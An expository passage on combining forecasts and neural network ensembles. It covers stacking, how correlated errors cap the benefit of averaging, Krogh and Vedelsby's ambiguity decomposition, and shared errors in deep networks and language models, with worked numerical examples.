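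Other remedies changed how the weights were chosen instead of dropping networks. Perrone wrote in *Pulling It All Together*, his summary of a 1993 workshop, that the statistician Jerome Friedman had reported simulations in which averaging with no negative weights did better than choosing one estimator by cross-validation. Ruling out negative weights would prevent D from getting −0.5. Merz and Pazzani (1996), in *Combining Neural Network Regression Estimates with Regularized Linear Weights*, kept every network but based the weights on a few main patterns of variation in the outputs. Small differences between near-duplicates have little effect on those patterns, so the duplicates get similar weights. Of the methods they compared, theirs was the most robust as the networks became more redundant.

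Lagari, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2021), in *Eliminating Multicollinearity Issues in Neural Network Ensembles*, avoided inverting a large matrix by adding one network at a time. They penalized each new network during training if its errors correlated positively with those of the current combination, then added it using the two-predictor formula. In one test, six networks learned a wavy curve from 38 points. The final combination had a mean squared error of 0.14 on those points, compared with 0.38 for the best single network. On the other points of the curve, the combination's error fell from 0.33 with one network to 0.09 with six.

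### Learning how to combine

David Wolpert, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, treated combination as a learning problem of its own. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, started with several learning methods, which could be neural networks or anything else that predicts from examples. His procedure has four steps:

1. Leave out one training example, train every method on the rest, and record each method's prediction for the example left out.
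2. Repeat this for every example. Each one gives a row with the methods' predictions and the correct answer.
3. Train another learner on these rows, so that it learns to get from the predictions to the correct answer.
4. Retrain the original methods on all the examples. For a new input, pass their predictions to the learner from step 3.

If two methods predict 0.7 and 0.4 for an example whose correct answer is 0.6, that example's row contains 0.7 and 0.4 as inputs and 0.6 as the target. With 100 examples and three methods, the procedure takes 300 training runs to create the rows and three more to retrain the methods. Leaving out larger blocks of examples takes fewer runs, and Wolpert recommended this when training is slow.

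Errors on the training examples would be a poor guide for setting the weights, because a network can memorize those examples. It would then have no error on them and get all the weight, however badly it predicted new inputs. Forecasters avoid this problem when they use a record of real forecasts, since each forecast came before its outcome.

Wolpert showed that familiar ways of combining predictors are special cases of his procedure. If the learner in step 3 can only choose the column with the smallest error, the result is ordinary selection by cross-validation. If it ignores the rows and averages its inputs, the result is the simple average. A linear fit gives a weighted average, so Granger and Ramanathan's regression is also a special case, with past forecasts as the rows. Wolpert called the first two "extraordinarily dumb" and expected a more sophisticated learner to do better, because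 it could combine the predictions differently for different inputs.

Wolpert reported that stacking improved on the separate methods in a version of the NETtalk pronunciation task. He thought people should use some form of it for almost any real problem, though he admitted that a single method would sometimes do better. The economists' experience is a reason for caution, because a more flexible combining rule has more to estimate. Wolpert called the choice of methods and inputs a "black art". Ting and Witten later reported in *Issues in Stacked Generalization* that, for classification, they got the best results when the combining learner received each method's confidence in its answer as well as the predicted class.

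Stacking is better suited to combining different learning methods than repeated runs of one network. Step 4 trains new networks, so the combination learned in step 3 applies to a training procedure rather than a particular network. If ten networks differ only in their random starts, none of the ten columns is systematically better, so the best weights are equal. Perrone and Cooper's method doesn't have this limitation because it measures the errors of the same trained networks it combines.

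Wolpert also used stacking with only one method. The extra learner predicts that method's error on a new input, and Wolpert subtracted half of the predicted error, "just to be conservative". Liu and Vasnev's correction to the airline forecasts has the same form, including the factor of one half.

### What the fields knew of each other

Hansen and Salamon listed sixteen references in 1990, and none was about combining forecasts. Perrone and Cooper cited Hansen and Salamon, Lincoln and Skrzypek, and statisticians who had studied resampling, but no forecasters, although Clemen's review had been published three years earlier. They rediscovered the general formula 18 years after Newbold and Granger published it. They also rediscovered its special case for uncorrelated errors and its instability when predictors are very similar.

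An earlier link was with finance. In 1991 G. Mani published an article on using "portfolios" of neural networks to lower the variance of decisions, much as economists compare combined forecasts to a portfolio of shares. At the 1993 workshop, John Moody told neural network researchers that networks predicted the US index of industrial production better than standard models, and that combining the networks' forecasts by averaging improved them further.

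Citations of the forecasting literature followed in the mid-1990s. In *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-Network Ensemble* (1996), Opitz and Shavlik cited Clemen's review twice, once for the general benefit of combining and once for the success of simple averages. They nevertheless weighted their networks by accuracy on held-out data, because "one should believe accurate models more than inaccurate ones". Sharkey and Sharkey cited Granger's 1989 article the next year, and in 1999 Tumer and Ghosh mentioned "forecast combining" as the econometricians' name for the same idea. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues gave the fullest acknowledgment in *Diversity Creation Methods* (2004). They described Perrone's work as the first major study of combining regression estimators in machine learning, noted that Hashem had reached many of the same results independently, and credited Bates and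 Granger and Clemen with earlier work in forecasting.

Forecasters also borrowed from neural network research. *Forecast combining with neural networks* (1996) used neural networks to combine forecasts of stock market volatility in the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain. The nonlinear combinations generally had lower mean squared errors on new data than the traditional linear ones. But the two fields never came to exchange ideas routinely. When Lagari and colleagues reviewed the history of combining estimators in 2021, they started with Wolpert rather than Bates and Granger.

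Neural network researchers added control over the predictors, which forecasters largely lacked. They could change a network's starting weights, training examples or number of hidden neurons, and then decide which networks to keep. A treasury official can choose among forecasts, but she can't retrain the forecasters to make different mistakes.

Opitz and Shavlik made this an explicit search. Their program, ADDEMUP, creates new networks by mutating and recombining the designs of existing ones. It trains them with extra emphasis on the examples the current ensemble gets wrong, then keeps the 20 networks with the best scores for accuracy plus disagreement with the rest. They tested it on three tasks that help locate genes in DNA and one from the telephone company NYNEX. In some runs, the networks started from approximate rules experts had written for the task. The table gives error rates on test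 data.

| Method | Promoters (DNA) | Splice junctions (DNA) | Ribosome-binding sites (DNA) | NYNEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 networks | 6.6% | 7.8% | 10.7% | 37.0% |
| Bagging, 20 networks | 4.6% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 35.7% |
| ADDEMUP | 4.6% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.9% |
| Search for accuracy only, with expert rules | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 35.6% |
| ADDEMUP, with expert rules | 2.9% | 3.6% | 7.5% | 34.7% |

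Without the expert rules, ADDEMUP examined 250 networks and did no better than bagging on two of the four tasks. The search was more useful when all the networks started from the same rules and would otherwise have been much alike. There, on all four tasks, ADDEMUP beat a similar search that scored networks only on accuracy, though the difference for splice junctions was not statistically significant.

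## How much do shared errors limit the gain from combining?

Similar predictors, such as networks that start from the same expert rules, tend to make the same errors. A short formula shows how much these shared errors reduce the gain from simple averaging.

### The part of the error that stays

Suppose N unbiased predictors all have the same error variance v, and every pair has the same error correlation r. As in Perrone and Cooper's derivation, the average's squared error consists of N squared errors and N(N − 1) products of two different predictors' errors, all divided by N². Here the squared errors average v and the products average rv, so the error variance of the average is

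[Nv + N(N − 1)rv] / N² = v × [r + (1 − r)/N]

If r is positive, one can treat each error as the sum of a part that every predictor shares, with variance rv, and a private part, with variance (1 − r)v. Averaging divides the variance of the private part by N and does not change the shared part. The table uses v = 1.

| Predictors | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
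| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent predictors would do as well. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked this out for errors that follow a joint normal distribution. For equally accurate experts, as *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the result, the number is

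N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

When r is 0.6, five experts are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than 1.7. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991), a later note on this result, describes what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

How much an extra predictor helps depends on how closely its errors correlate with those of the others. If five predictors each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, their simple average has an error variance of 0.68. Adding more predictors like these can't reduce it below 0.60, but adding one equally accurate predictor whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs reduces it to 0.50.

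Negative correlations would help even more, but the average correlation in a large group can't be far below zero. If A's errors are the opposite of B's and of C's, then B and C must make the same errors. The variance of the combined error can't be negative, so r can't be less than −1/(N − 1). Two predictors' errors can therefore cancel exactly, but the average correlation among eleven predictors can't be below −0.1. Li, Paffenroth and Berthiaume (2021), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, give the same limit for the correlations between classifiers' predictions.

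### How many forecasts are enough?

Averaging can reduce the variance from v to no lower than rv. N predictors achieve a fraction 1 − 1/N of that possible reduction, so two give half of it, three give two thirds, five give 80% and ten give 90%. The correlation determines the size of the possible reduction but doesn't affect the fraction of it that N predictors achieve.

Forecasters and psychologists had reached similar numbers by different methods. Robin Hogarth used the theory of mental tests to conclude in 1978 that people should consult 6 to 20 forecasters. According to Clemen, Robert Libby and Roger Blashfield reported the same year that the first two or three judges brought most of the improvement. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reports their conclusion as an optimum of five to nine judges. The two accounts are compatible, since three judges provide most of the gain and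 nine provide nearly all of it.

Spyros Makridakis and Robert Winkler did the corresponding study of statistical methods in 1983, using the forecasts from the M-competition. In *Averages of Forecasts*, they found that as they averaged more methods, accuracy improved and the choice of methods mattered less. Armstrong reports that averaging five methods achieved most of the possible reduction in error.

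Hogarth also advised using more forecasters when they differ more. This follows from the formula if each added forecaster must reduce the error variance by at least c to justify its cost. The best number is then about √((1 − r)v/c). If c is 1% of v, the best number is three forecasters when r is 0.9, six when it is 0.6 and nine when it is 0.2.

The agreement between these studies is less impressive than it looks. Researchers usually report the average result over many groups of each size. If they include every possible group, each pair of forecasters appears equally often. The mean squared error must then follow the same curve, with the forecasters' average squared error in place of v and the average product of two forecasters' errors in place of rv. This is true even if some forecasters are much better than others. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few forecasts almost as a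 matter of arithmetic, and the real finding is the height of the floor.

American economists share much of their forecast error, which limits the gain from combining their forecasts. Roy Batchelor and Pami Dua studied 22 economists who forecast output, inflation, profits and unemployment. According to Armstrong, combining any two reduced the mean squared error by 9.2% on average. That implies a correlation of about 0.82 between their errors, and so a reduction of 16.6% with ten economists. Batchelor and Dua reported 16.4%. With the same correlation, adding more economists could never reduce the error by more than about 18%.

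Magazine executives shared less of their error. In *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, Ashton and Ashton (1985) asked 13 managers and sales staff at Time, Inc. to forecast how many advertising pages *Time* would sell in a year. Each made 42 forecasts from five figures, such as the pages already sold that quarter, without knowing which year the figures came from. Ashton and Ashton averaged the forecasts of every possible group and measured the average size of the error as a percentage of the true figure. If the distribution of errors keeps roughly the same shape as the groups grow, this measure should follow the square root of the formula, and a correlation of 0.43 fits their results well.

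| Forecasters | Average error found | Error from the formula, r = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.52% | 10.52% |
| 2 | 8.89% | 8.90% |
| 3 | 8.23% | 8.28% |
| 5 | 7.69% | 7.76% |
| 10 | 7.28% | 7.34% |
| 13 | 7.19% | 7.24% |

(Armstrong puts the gain from four of these forecasters at about 3.5%. In the original table the error falls from 10.52% to 7.89%, which is a quarter.)

The forecasters varied widely in accuracy. The best had an error of 3.85% alone, far lower than that of all 13 combined, and the worst had an error of 20.24%. Larger groups mainly protected against relying on a poor forecaster. Every group of eight did better than the typical individual. When an experienced executive ranked the 13 by their likely accuracy and Ashton and Ashton weighted the forecasts by those ranks, the full group's error fell to about 5.7%. Weights based on seniority did worse than equal weights.

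Much of the error that remained after averaging was probably avoidable. A regression on the same five figures had an average error of 4.22% on the last 12 cases. Those cases may have been easier than the others, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the staff misread the figures in the same way.

Under the formula, eight networks achieve 88% of the possible reduction in squared error, even if each network is as different from every other as the first two were. One should therefore expect the gains to level off early in any population. This casts doubt on Perrone and Cooper's inference that a population contains few networks with really different errors, which they based on a score that levelled off after six or eight networks. Their score wasn't a squared error, so the comparison is loose. Opitz and Maclin's finding that ten to fifteen networks were sufficient is also what one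 should expect from any population.

There is also recent evidence that adding forecasters can do harm. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined panels of human experts whose answers could be checked against the truth. Larger panels had better statistical accuracy, meaning that the experts' stated probabilities better matched what happened, but they also had larger percentage errors. Cooke found that these errors are "very fat tailed", so enormous misses are much more common than under a normal distribution. The formula gives little guidance with such errors, because it needs a finite variance that can be estimated from a modest number of cases. If nine experts say 100 and a tenth says 10,000, the average is 1,090, while the median is 100. Armstrong recommended dropping the highest and lowest forecasts when there are at least five, though he called this advice speculative because forecasters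 had not studied it.

### Looking for different sources

Since the floor depends on r, it makes sense to combine forecasts that come from different information or methods. Gerald Lobo and R. D. Nair tested this on quarterly earnings forecasts for 96 firms. Armstrong reports that averaging two sets of analysts' judgments reduced the percentage error by 0.6% compared with the typical component forecast. Averaging two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, and averaging a judgment with an extrapolation reduced it by 5.2%.

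Batchelor and Dua likewise found that combining forecasts from economists with different assumptions, such as Keynesians and monetarists, helped more than combining forecasts from economists with similar ones. Combining forecasts from economists who used different methods also helped, though less clearly, perhaps because many of the economists used more than one method.

A study of intensive-care patients shows that one group of forecasters can share errors that another group doesn't. Winkler and Roy Poses collected doctors' predictions of whether 231 patients would survive. They averaged the predictions within four groups: interns, fellows, attending physicians and primary care physicians. Averaging the four group averages reduced the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a probability forecast, by another 12% compared with one group's average. Some of the groups had only four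 members, so part of this gain came from averaging out private errors that remained. But averaging the predictions of 23 interns should already have removed most of their private errors.

### Average error minus disagreement

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby approached the problem from another side. In 1995 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, related an ensemble's error to how far its members disagree. Let d be the true value, fᵢ the prediction of member i, wᵢ its weight and F the weighted average of the predictions. A member's error can be split in two:

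fᵢ − d = (fᵢ − F) + (F − d)

Square both sides, multiply by the weights and add up over the members. Since the weights add up to one, the result is

Σwᵢ(fᵢ − d)² = Σwᵢ(fᵢ − F)² + (F − d)² + 2(F − d) × Σwᵢ(fᵢ − F)

The last sum is zero because F is the weighted average of the fᵢ. Rearranging gives

(F − d)² = Σwᵢ(fᵢ − d)² − Σwᵢ(fᵢ − F)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the "ambiguity".

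If two members of an ensemble predict 8 and 13 when the true value is 10, their average is 10.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. The members' own squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. Each prediction is 2.5 from the ensemble's, so the disagreement is 2.5² = 6.25, and 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25. If the first prediction had been 12 instead of 8, both members would have been as accurate as before, but they would have missed on the same side. The disagreement would have been only 0.25, and the ensemble's squared error would have been 6.5 − 0.25 = 6.25.

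This is an identity, so it holds for every prediction, with no assumption about bias, correlation or equal accuracy. Averaged over many cases, it agrees with the formula for a common correlation, because N equally accurate predictors have an average disagreement of v(1 − r)(1 − 1/N), and subtracting that from v leaves v[r + (1 − r)/N].

If no weight is negative, the disagreement can't be negative either. The ensemble is therefore never worse than its average member, but it can easily be worse than its best member, as happened with the *Time* forecasters.

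The disagreement has one practical advantage over the error, which is that nobody needs the true answer to measure it. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to estimate weights. For two networks, the average product of their errors is

(E₁ + E₂ − G) / 2

where E₁ and E₂ are their mean squared errors and G is the average squared gap between their outputs. A researcher needs correct answers only for E₁ and E₂, and can measure G on as many unlabelled inputs as she likes. Economists had struggled to estimate correlations from a few dozen past errors, and they had no supply of extra inputs to draw on. In Krogh and Vedelsby's test, the weights they estimated this way clearly improved on equal ones.

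The average squared error of an ensemble's members can't be smaller than their disagreement, so if they disagree a lot, some of them must be far from the true value. But close agreement doesn't show that the ensemble's own error is small, because the members may all be wrong in the same direction. Predictions of 12 and 13 are close together, but both are well above a true value of 10. Cooke likewise found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

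Disagreement among networks does warn of error, and Krogh and Vedelsby used it to select training examples for an ensemble of five networks. At each step they measured the networks' disagreement on 800 random inputs and requested the correct answer for the input with the most disagreement. The ensemble learned significantly better than one trained on random examples.

### Disagreement that costs accuracy

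"We want the networks to disagree!" Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, but they added that the networks' individual errors must not grow. Suppose two networks predict 8 and 13 when the true value is 10. If their predictions move to 5 and 16, the disagreement rises from 6.25 to 30.25, but the average squared error rises from 6.5 to 30.5, so the ensemble's squared error stays at 0.25. If they move to 8 and 16 instead, the disagreement rises to 16 and the ensemble's squared error rises to 4.

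The simplest case is random noise. If we add an independent random number with variance s to each of five networks' outputs, the networks' average squared error rises by s but their disagreement rises by only 0.8s, so the ensemble's squared error rises by 0.2s.

Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks, each with 20 hidden neurons, to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples. To make the networks differ, they held back a different set of examples from each. Holding back 40 gave about the same ensemble error as holding back none, apparently because the extra disagreement only offset the loss of training data. In other experiments, the curve of ensemble error against the number of examples held back took "almost any form".

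The ensemble's expected error can also be divided into three parts, as Brown and colleagues show. Imagine training the same kind of network many times on fresh examples from fresh random starts. Its bias is how far its average output is from the truth, and its variance is how much the output varies between runs. For N networks with equal weights, the expected squared error is

(average bias)² + (average variance)/N + (1 − 1/N) × (average covariance)

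Adding networks reduces the part of the combined error that comes from the variance of the individual networks. It doesn't remove a bias that the networks share or any tendency for their outputs to vary together. Variance also appears in both of Krogh and Vedelsby's terms, the average error and the disagreement, so one can't simply raise the disagreement without changing the average error.

Shared errors affect which networks one should combine. Suppose cautiously fitted networks have a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 2, while overfitted ones have a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 5.

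| Expected squared error | Cautious | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Ten, if their variation is uncorrelated | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Ten, if it has a correlation of 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The overfitted networks are worse alone but much better in a large ensemble, provided they don't overfit in the same way. Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, exactly solved a simple model of an ensemble of linear learners and likewise found that large ensembles benefit from members that overfit. The last row of the table is the reason for caution, because networks that overfit the same training examples will learn many of the same accidental details.

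### The same limit for classifiers

Tumer and Ghosh's result for classifiers that estimate the probability of each class has a matching form when the networks' errors are correlated. As Brown and colleagues give it, averaging multiplies the extra error, the part above what the best possible classifier would make, by

[1 + δ(N − 1)] / N

where δ is the correlation between the networks' errors in estimating the probabilities. This is r + (1 − r)/N written differently. In the earlier example, with an unavoidable error of 5% and networks that each err on 8% of inputs, a δ of 0.6 raises the error of three averaged networks from 6% to 7.2%. An unlimited number would err on 6.8%.

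The derivation assumes that the errors in the probabilities average zero, have the same variance for every network and are independent between classes. It also assumes that the true probabilities rise or fall steadily near the boundary between two classes. Fabio Roli and Giorgio Fumera later relaxed some of these conditions and allowed unequal weights.

No equally simple result exists for networks that output only a class, like those whose votes Hansen and Salamon combined. Brown and colleagues explain that class labels have no order, so a covariance between them is undefined. One can still measure how often two networks are wrong together, but the correlation between their errors doesn't determine how accurate a vote will be.

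Two tasks can have the same single-network error rate and the same correlation between networks' errors, but very different error rates under a large vote. In the earlier task, 80% of inputs have a failure rate of 0.05 and 20% have a failure rate of 0.6. In a second task, 32% of inputs have a failure rate of 0.48 and the rest have one of about 0.009. In both tasks, a single network errs on 16% of inputs and the correlation between two networks' errors is 0.36. A very large vote errs on 20% of inputs in the first task and on practically none in the second, though the second result would take thousands of networks.

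When failures are rare, even a very small correlation between them can matter. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that failures in two of their programs had a correlation of about 0.02 to 0.05, which was enough to make votes among three programs fail more than 30 times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Making networks err differently

In *Combining the Predictions of Multiple Classifiers* (1995), Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik thought that the usual way of training networks might make their errors alike. Researchers start backpropagation from small random weights, so every network begins near the point where all the weights are zero. Maclin and Shavlik argued that training may then reach only a few of the possible local minima, which would undermine Hansen and Salamon's assumption that the networks err independently.

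They proposed using competitive learning to start each network's weights far from zero. For each training input, the neuron whose weights match the input best moves its weights closer to it, so different neurons come to respond to different groups of inputs. Backpropagation then trains the network from these starting weights.

Their worry was reasonable, but ordinary random starts worked better than it implies, both in Maclin's later tests with Opitz and in a comparison of image classifiers by Fort and colleagues. Ordinary starts clearly don't make the networks' errors independent, though, so methods that make the networks differ more could still help.

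Li, Paffenroth and Berthiaume did this with deep networks, which have many layers. They took several networks that already matched the best available and trained them together for a few more passes, adding a training term that rewarded low correlation between them as well as accuracy. The resulting ensembles cut the original networks' error rates by a factor of two to six and also beat ensembles trained in the standard way. If Tumer and Ghosh's formula applied, a sixfold reduction would need a correlation below one sixth, unless the extra training had also made the individual networks more accurate.

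They also proved that accuracy limits how different the predictions can be. On a task with two equally common classes, five classifiers that are each right 95% of the time, and equally accurate on both classes, must have an average correlation of at least 0.76 between their predictions. The predictions agree mostly because they are right, so this high correlation doesn't rule out a gain from combining them. Even if no two of the five ever made a mistake on the same input, their predictions would have a correlation of 0.80.

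### Shared errors in modern models

The deep networks in an ordinary ensemble still share most of their errors. One can estimate how much they share from the 2024 results of Lion and colleagues, who averaged the outputs of five networks. The table shows the correlation that would explain the improvement from averaging if each network's whole error rate were extra error in Tumer and Ghosh's sense. Part of the error is probably unavoidable, in which case the true correlations are lower.

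| Image collection | Five networks from one basin | Five from separate starts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.79 |

These values are about as high as the one for Batchelor and Dua's economists. Separate starts lower the correlation, as Hansen and Salamon expected, and help more on the harder collections. On CIFAR-100, the error fell from 26.6% with one network to 21.8% with five. But if that drop is 80% of the possible gain, an unlimited number of networks would still misclassify 20.6% of images.

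Repeated answers from one language model have even more in common. The model, its training data and the question are the same each time, and only the random choice of words differs. More votes therefore make the result more likely to be the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty predicts this and explains the reversal that Chen and colleagues saw on physics questions. Liu's 2026 experiments with maximum-entropy curves suggest that smooth estimates of difficulty are too optimistic here.

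Language models trained by different companies can still make the same mistakes. In the 2026 test of Colombian law, models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option. Hansen and Salamon assumed that wrong answers scatter at random, which suited their ten random patterns but fails badly on such questions. However, the test covers one subject in one format, and models that chose the same tempting option might have made different mistakes if they had written their own answers.
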